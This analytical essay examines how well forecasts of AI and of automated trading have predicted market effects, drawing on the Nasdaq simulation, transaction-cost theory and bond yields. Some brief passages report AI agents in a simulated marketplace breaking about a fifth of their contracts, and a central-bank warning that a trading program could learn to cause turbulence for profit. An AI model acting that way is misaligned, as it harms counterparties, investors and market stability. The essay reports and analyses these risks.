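### Forecasting the technology and forecasting its effects

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems.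 AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result when Todd wrote. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, by a small margin.

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. That was fairly easy to predict over 18 months, but revenue was harder. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. The record therefore doesn't fit the simple claim that people underestimate the technology and overestimate its economic effects.

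The finance scholars, by contrast, got the technology right. Even knowing in 1999 exactly how fast computers would be in 2010 would not have helped them much, because that year's flash crash came from how traders had set up their programs in response to one another's. Better forecasts of AI's abilities will leave the same gap in predicting its effects unless someone also works out how people will respond.

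### The simulation that Nasdaq commissioned

One group of forecasters from the period did try to work this out. In 1998 Alfred Berkeley, the president of Nasdaq, was worried that share prices were rising much faster than earnings. According to CIO Insight's *Case Study* (2003), he asked Nasdaq's chairman, who had been Microsoft's chief financial officer, what Microsoft would do about such a puzzle. The chairman said it would hire the smartest people in the world, and he named BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe. Over nearly three years, BiosGroup's scientists built a computer simulation of Nasdaq.

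Outkin's *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* describes the model, which had one share, simulated investors and dealers, and the exchange's actual rules. The share's true value moved at random, and investors had only noisy information about it. Some compared the price with their estimate of the value, while others followed the trend. Dealers set quotes, watched incoming orders and tried to make money. The team wrote some of the dealers' strategies by hand and let others develop through trial and error. Whenever a trader went bankrupt, a new one with a different strategy replaced it.

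Nasdaq supplied records identifying the dealer behind each trade, so the team could fit the simulated dealers to real ones. For the simpler strategies, the simulated dealers matched 60% to 70% of what the real dealers did. The match was far from perfect, but very few researchers had such data.

The team then changed one rule, cutting the price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, as US exchanges were planning to do, and watched how the dealers reacted. Suppose a dealer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20. A rival who wants to be first in line must bid at least one step more, which costs an extra $62.50 on the whole order with sixteenths and $10 with cents. The builders called this strategy *parasitic* because it takes advantage of the dealer's quote and adds little liquidity of its own. As it gets cheaper, traders have less reason to post large quotes at the prices they are really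 willing to accept.

The team made the six predictions before Nasdaq began the switch on 12 March 2001, and it had presented at least some of its work at a conference in March 2000.

| Prediction | How the builders scored it | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices will track value less well | Strong but indirect support | Short-lived noise in US share prices fell as price steps shrank |
| Volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | Not on the list of confirmed results | The range is too wide to be much of a test |
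| Investors may not gain on average | Not every kind of investor gained | Large investors' trading costs fell by 30% to 53% |
| Dealers will change strategy abruptly | Unambiguous support | The same thing had happened when steps shrank in 1997 |
| Spreads will bunch at certain sizes | Quotes did bunch | – |
| Parasitic strategies will work better | More stepping ahead of customers' orders | Shares on display at the best prices fell by two thirds |

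Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of the six predictions as having come true. The one that failed was probably the prediction about volume. The model's builders did the scoring themselves. Darley and Outkin (2007), in *Validation*, a chapter of their book on the project, compared the predictions with what happened, using a study by Nasdaq's economists. In the table, the first and third predictions look too gloomy against evidence from outside the project, and the fourth had a precedent in data the team already held. Three out of six is a fairer total, and two of those three predictions are hedged with "may".

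It was still a better forecast than most. The prediction about parasites was specific, it did not follow from the general expectation that smaller steps would help investors, and it described a real drawback of the change. Unlike the optimists, the builders asked how dealers would behave after the rule changed instead of assuming they would carry on as before at a lower price.

Extreme price moves appeared in the simulation without anyone putting them there. The share's true value followed a bell curve, and the program had no herding in it, yet large moves in the price were much more common than a bell curve allows. They disappeared when the team measured prices fifty periods apart. Bunched spreads also appeared with no collusion among the simulated dealers. (The real Nasdaq dealers of the early 1990s are another matter, given the recorded telephone calls.)

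Berkeley had asked for a way to stop the technology bubble from growing, and the project didn't give him one. It could hardly have done so, because the model took a share's true value as an input, and the main argument in 1999 was about what that value was. The model also covered only one exchange. Outkin's slides list ways real traders can escape a forecast like this one, such as leaving, inventing new strategies, lobbying the regulator or setting up their own exchange. Traders did most of these things after 2001.

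### Six rules, one from each premise

Each premise of the forecast that automated trading would perfect markets failed at a particular step, and each failure suggests a question a forecaster could have asked in 1999.

1. *Forecast ordinary days and the worst days separately.* Premise 1 went from cheap trading to dependable trading. Suppose a spread used to be 0.10 every day, and is now 0.02 on 250 days of the year and 2.00 on the other two. The average has fallen by almost two thirds, and somebody who has to sell on one of the bad days pays twenty times as much as before. A single forecast of "liquidity" can't be right about both.

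2. *Treat a theoretical limit as a direction without a date.* Premise 2 took the cost of information to zero and the errors in prices with it. Merton and Bodie's "zero marginal transactions costs" was a limit of the same kind. Such limits are useful for guessing which way things will move. To say how far, a forecaster has to name the next obstacle, which for information turned out to be checking whether a pattern is real.

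3. *Ask who loses, and why they stay.* Before costs, whatever some traders earn above the market's average return, others must earn below it. A forecast in which clever machines profit therefore needs a supply of losers, and premise 3 had them leaving. The pension fund stayed because it had money to invest, and the gambler because gambling is fun.

4. *Ask what stays scarce when intelligence is cheap.* The funds in premise 4 knew the right price and lacked other things. They needed capital that nobody could withdraw, and clients and lenders who trusted them. Speed is scarce in a different way, because only being faster than one's rivals counts, and no amount of progress can make everybody faster than everybody else.

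5. *Ask whether the errors are shared.* Counting traders is not enough. With the correlation of 0.25 in the earlier example, even a thousand programs are together only about as accurate as four independent ones.

6. *State the conditions.* Premise 6 had profit-seeking machines settling at the competitive price, whatever the machines were. In De Luca's experiments the winner changed with a setting that nobody had thought important. Varian's forecast has aged best because it had an "unless" in it, and the condition told readers what to watch.

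The sixth rule is hard to follow even for AI systems that forecast well. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The first remaining challenge he lists is conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Nearly all questions about the effects of a new technology are conditional.

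### Will AI agents remove the cost of doing business?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Finding a supplier, haggling, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it all take work, so it is often cheaper to hire somebody and tell them what to do. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents, programs that act for a person or a firm, may soon do these chores at very low cost. If they can, firms will buy many things that they now make themselves, and markets will appear for deals that used to be worth less than the cost of arranging them.

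They add some less obvious gains. An agent doesn't get tired or impatient, so it could begin negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead, with dozens of landlords at once. It could also rank thousands of possible employers for someone. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers and jobs so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, but the method requires long rankings that few people have the patience to write.

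Many economists made a very similar forecast about the internet, expecting it to end price differences between sellers of the same product, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues suggest one reason, which shouldn't apply to AI agents. Comparing prices takes a person's time, which becomes more valuable as people get richer, whereas an agent uses only computing power.

Prices may also stay above cost because agents help shoppers find products that suit them, and this effect grows as agents improve. Suppose gas grills cost 80 to make, and a shopper who can't tell them apart values each at 100. Sellers undercut one another until the price is 80, which leaves her with a gain of 20. Now an agent finds the grill that suits her best, worth 130 to her, while the next best is worth 110. The seller of the best grill can charge 100 and still keep the sale, since buying the next best at 80 would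 leave her no better off. She pays 20 more, but her gain rises to 30. A successful agent can therefore raise prices and make shoppers better off at the same time, whereas "closer to the competitive ideal" suggests lower prices.

Applying the rule about losers turns up some obvious ones. Phone companies earn money from customers who choose the wrong contract, and websites earn it from people who click on advertisements. Shahidi and colleagues expect these firms to respond by making prices harder to compare and writing pages designed to influence agents. Platforms could also block other people's agents altogether. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the paper, Rothschild expects the big platforms' computing and data advantages to shrink, but warns that these platforms could still make switching difficult by limiting which agents may talk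 to each other.

Trust is the main thing that stays scarce. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace of self-interested AI agents. The agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or about 21%, and those that had suffered a breach became less willing to sign any contract. Offering a mediator worked best. Agents that traded directly when a mediator was available didn't cheat at all, probably because the other side could always have gone to the mediator.

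People will deliberately reintroduce some transaction costs. If anyone can send a thousand applications or post a thousand reviews, an application or a review no longer shows that someone cared enough to write it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posting and require proof of identity, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI programs for reading their pages. These measures can be seen as transaction costs that did not exist ten years ago.

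Early evidence also points to shared errors among AI agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2025 study in which AI shopping agents had systematic biases that depended heavily on the underlying model, so a million shoppers using one model would share its preferences. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents played a game in which customers must hire an expert who knows more than they do. The agents took part more readily than people had in the same game, but their business went to far fewer sellers. Both results come from artificial settings with current models. Better models may choose more sensibly, though not necessarily more independently.

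The paper has a question mark in its title, discusses congestion and calls the overall effect on welfare an open question. It treats equilibrium effects much more carefully than Merton and Bodie did, but it lacks a condition in Varian's style. On this evidence, a suitable forecast might be that agents will cut the cost of searching and haggling for most purchases, provided that platforms let outside agents in, and that the saving will be smallest where the buyer can't check what arrives.

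### Do interest rates show when transformative AI will come?

If prices already reflect what people know, we can use the bond market instead of making our own forecasts of AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made the best-known case for this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or wipes out humanity. People who expect to be very rich or dead in twenty years have little reason to save now, so lenders become scarce and long-term interest rates after inflation should be high. Chow and colleagues support the growth part of this argument with data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries.

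A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, and γ measures how fast extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Take ρ as 1% and γ as 1. With growth of 2% the rate is 3%, and with growth of 30% it is 31%.

Now suppose that investors think explosive growth might begin in twenty years, and consider a bond that pays 100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty.

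| Chance of explosive growth from year 20 | Price of the bond | Yearly yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 36.8 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 21.6 | 5.1% |
| Certain | 2.5 | 12.3% |

If growth explodes, the bond's payment of 100 will matter little to anyone, so buyers pay almost entirely for the possibility that growth doesn't explode. A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth therefore raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point. A one-in-ten chance of extinction before the bond pays would have nearly the same effect.

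At the end of March 2026 the real figure was 2.75%. Interviewed that month in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but nothing like what believers in imminent transformation should expect. The table supports him, since the yield would be several times as high if investors were confident of explosive growth within twenty years. But the yield can't be used to distinguish a 10% chance of such growth from no chance, because other things move it by more than a third of a point. By August 2026 it had passed 3%, while the US government was borrowing about 6% of GDP and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds so far that year, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券"吸金黑洞"推升实际收益率* (2026).

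Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in an online post, which allowed that low rates might instead mean the market was wrong. Premise 4 is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Someone convinced that transformation is twenty years away could bet on higher rates by selling borrowed thirty-year bonds. But if growth explodes, the profit arrives when money matters least, and if humanity dies out, it never arrives. The trade therefore pays only if other investors change their minds before then. If the yield soon rises from 3% to 5.1%, the bond loses nearly half its price and the trader makes a large profit. If it falls to 2%, the bond gains 35% and the trader's lenders will demand more collateral. Few people can hold such a position for years, so the market could be slow to price in a view that well-informed people already hold.

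The direction of AI's effect on interest rates is disputed too. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI may improve the quality of what people can buy more than it increases the quantity. If a dollar will buy something much better in 2045, people should save more today, and rates would fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds higher rates for a reason unrelated to abundance. In that model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on how wealthy it is when AI arrives, and competition to build wealth before then raises interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

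Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US government yields *fell* around the time of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which an online forecasting community moved its date for general AI closer. Under the formula, with γ at 2, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects large, but list several other explanations that their data can't rule out. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall a puzzle.

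Perhaps government bond yields reflect the state of government budgets more than expected growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from official rules of thumb for the US budget. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect and makes the debt safer, so lenders accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If they are right, good news about AI lowers government bond yields through its effect on the budget and raises them through its effect on people's saving, and the yields show only the net effect.

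Commentators in 2026 have used AI to explain both rises and falls in bond yields. In August, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank read rising yields as a sign of an expected productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). In early October, with the ten-year yield at 5.34%, strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). Two weeks later, the ten-year yield had fallen to 5.10% despite bad news on inflation, and Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to AI.

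Share prices are a worse guide, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. The invented stock is worth 2 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 100. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the growth of both its dividend and everyone's consumption. If γ is 1, the required return also rises by a point and the stock is still worth 100. If γ is 0.5, its value rises to 133, and if γ is 2, it falls to 67. Economists disagree about γ over roughly that range, and a risk of extinction would lower the value whatever γ is.

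Technology companies' spending on AI doesn't prove that forecasts about it are right, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the firms investing the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. Some may also be spending mainly because they fear that a competitor will develop advanced AI first.

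### What official bodies expect of AI in markets

Officials have also made forecasts, and theirs differ considerably from Merton's. In a chapter of the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, International Monetary Fund economists predicted that AI would improve risk management and deepen liquidity, but also make markets faster and more volatile under stress, especially if many AI models respond to a shock in the same way or shut themselves off. In their early data, funds that use AI to pick shares turned over their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for ordinary actively managed share funds, and several traded even more in the panic of March 2020. The AI funds were still small, so this is weak evidence at most.

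A month later the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The main market risks it described were that firms would depend on a few suppliers of models and computing, and that common models and data would make their trades more alike.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), and added another. A trading program might learn that it earns more in turbulent markets and then act to cause turbulence, without anyone intending it. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to hold back by the same kind of trial and error. But the warning was about a possible future market, since a 2024 survey by the Bank and the financial regulator had found that only about 2% of the uses of AI in British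 finance were fully autonomous.

These assessments follow most of the six rules. They treat quiet and stressed markets separately, cover shared errors and identify the supply of independent models as scarce. Their weakness is that almost every sentence uses "could", so they will look right whether or not AI causes a crash. The central-bank economists of 2001 hedged in much the same way. A forecast that could be scored would be, for instance, that if three suppliers provide the models behind more than half of trading, the next one-day fall of 5% will involve thinner order books than earlier falls of that size.

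### Where the comparison may break down

AI differs from the computers of the 1990s in ways that could make the forecast of perfect markets come true. For example, it might trade its own money. Many of the limits to arbitrage come from clients and lenders who can't tell a good bet from a bad one, and a program trading its own profits has no clients or lenders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting two founders whose claims he believes. One said their program had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, and the other said his was beating the stock market by 25%.

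Growing from there to a size that could correct the price of the whole market would take a while. At 25% a year, $10 million needs 38 years to become $50 billion, and at 100% a year it needs a little over twelve. Returns also tend to shrink as the sums grow, because small betting markets can't absorb billions. Money from outside investors would speed up the growth, but it would bring back the problem of clients who withdraw in a bad month. A better solution may be for a client's own AI to examine the fund's positions, since it could confirm that a losing bet was still sound. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients withdraw because they can't check this.

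AI could also reduce the number of noise traders, by advising them or trading for them. That would remove much of the risk that kept informed traders from acting in De Long and colleagues' model. Some trading not based on information would remain, because pension funds would still have to invest their contributions. Having fewer noise traders would also reduce the reward for research in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Still, the GameStop episode would probably not have happened if most small investors had taken sound advice.

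A single company might get so far ahead that it dominates trading. With enough money, it would avoid the failures that needed many traders, such as ten firms racing for the same stale quote or informed traders waiting for one another while a bubble grows. But it would still have a reason not to correct prices fully. If an asset trades at 100 but is worth 110, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by 1, a lone informed trader earns most by buying 500 shares and stopping at 105, since buying more would raise the price it pays on all of them. The market would be calmer, but prices would still be wrong, and one owner would get a much larger share of the gains.

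Finally, these lessons rest mainly on one case. US share trading went electronic once, during a technology bubble, a financial crisis and a change of rules, and nobody can rerun that history with human traders still in place. The failed forecast about internet prices is a second case, but economists remember it partly because it failed. The telegraph did narrow price gaps between cities, much as an optimist of the 1840s might have hoped. A few of the six rules drawn from the history of share trading probably apply only to that history. The rule about shared errors has the most support from elsewhere, because its arithmetic holds for any group of forecasters. The rule about who loses is the most likely to need changing, because wealth can grow outside trading, so a new technology there can leave nearly everybody better off.
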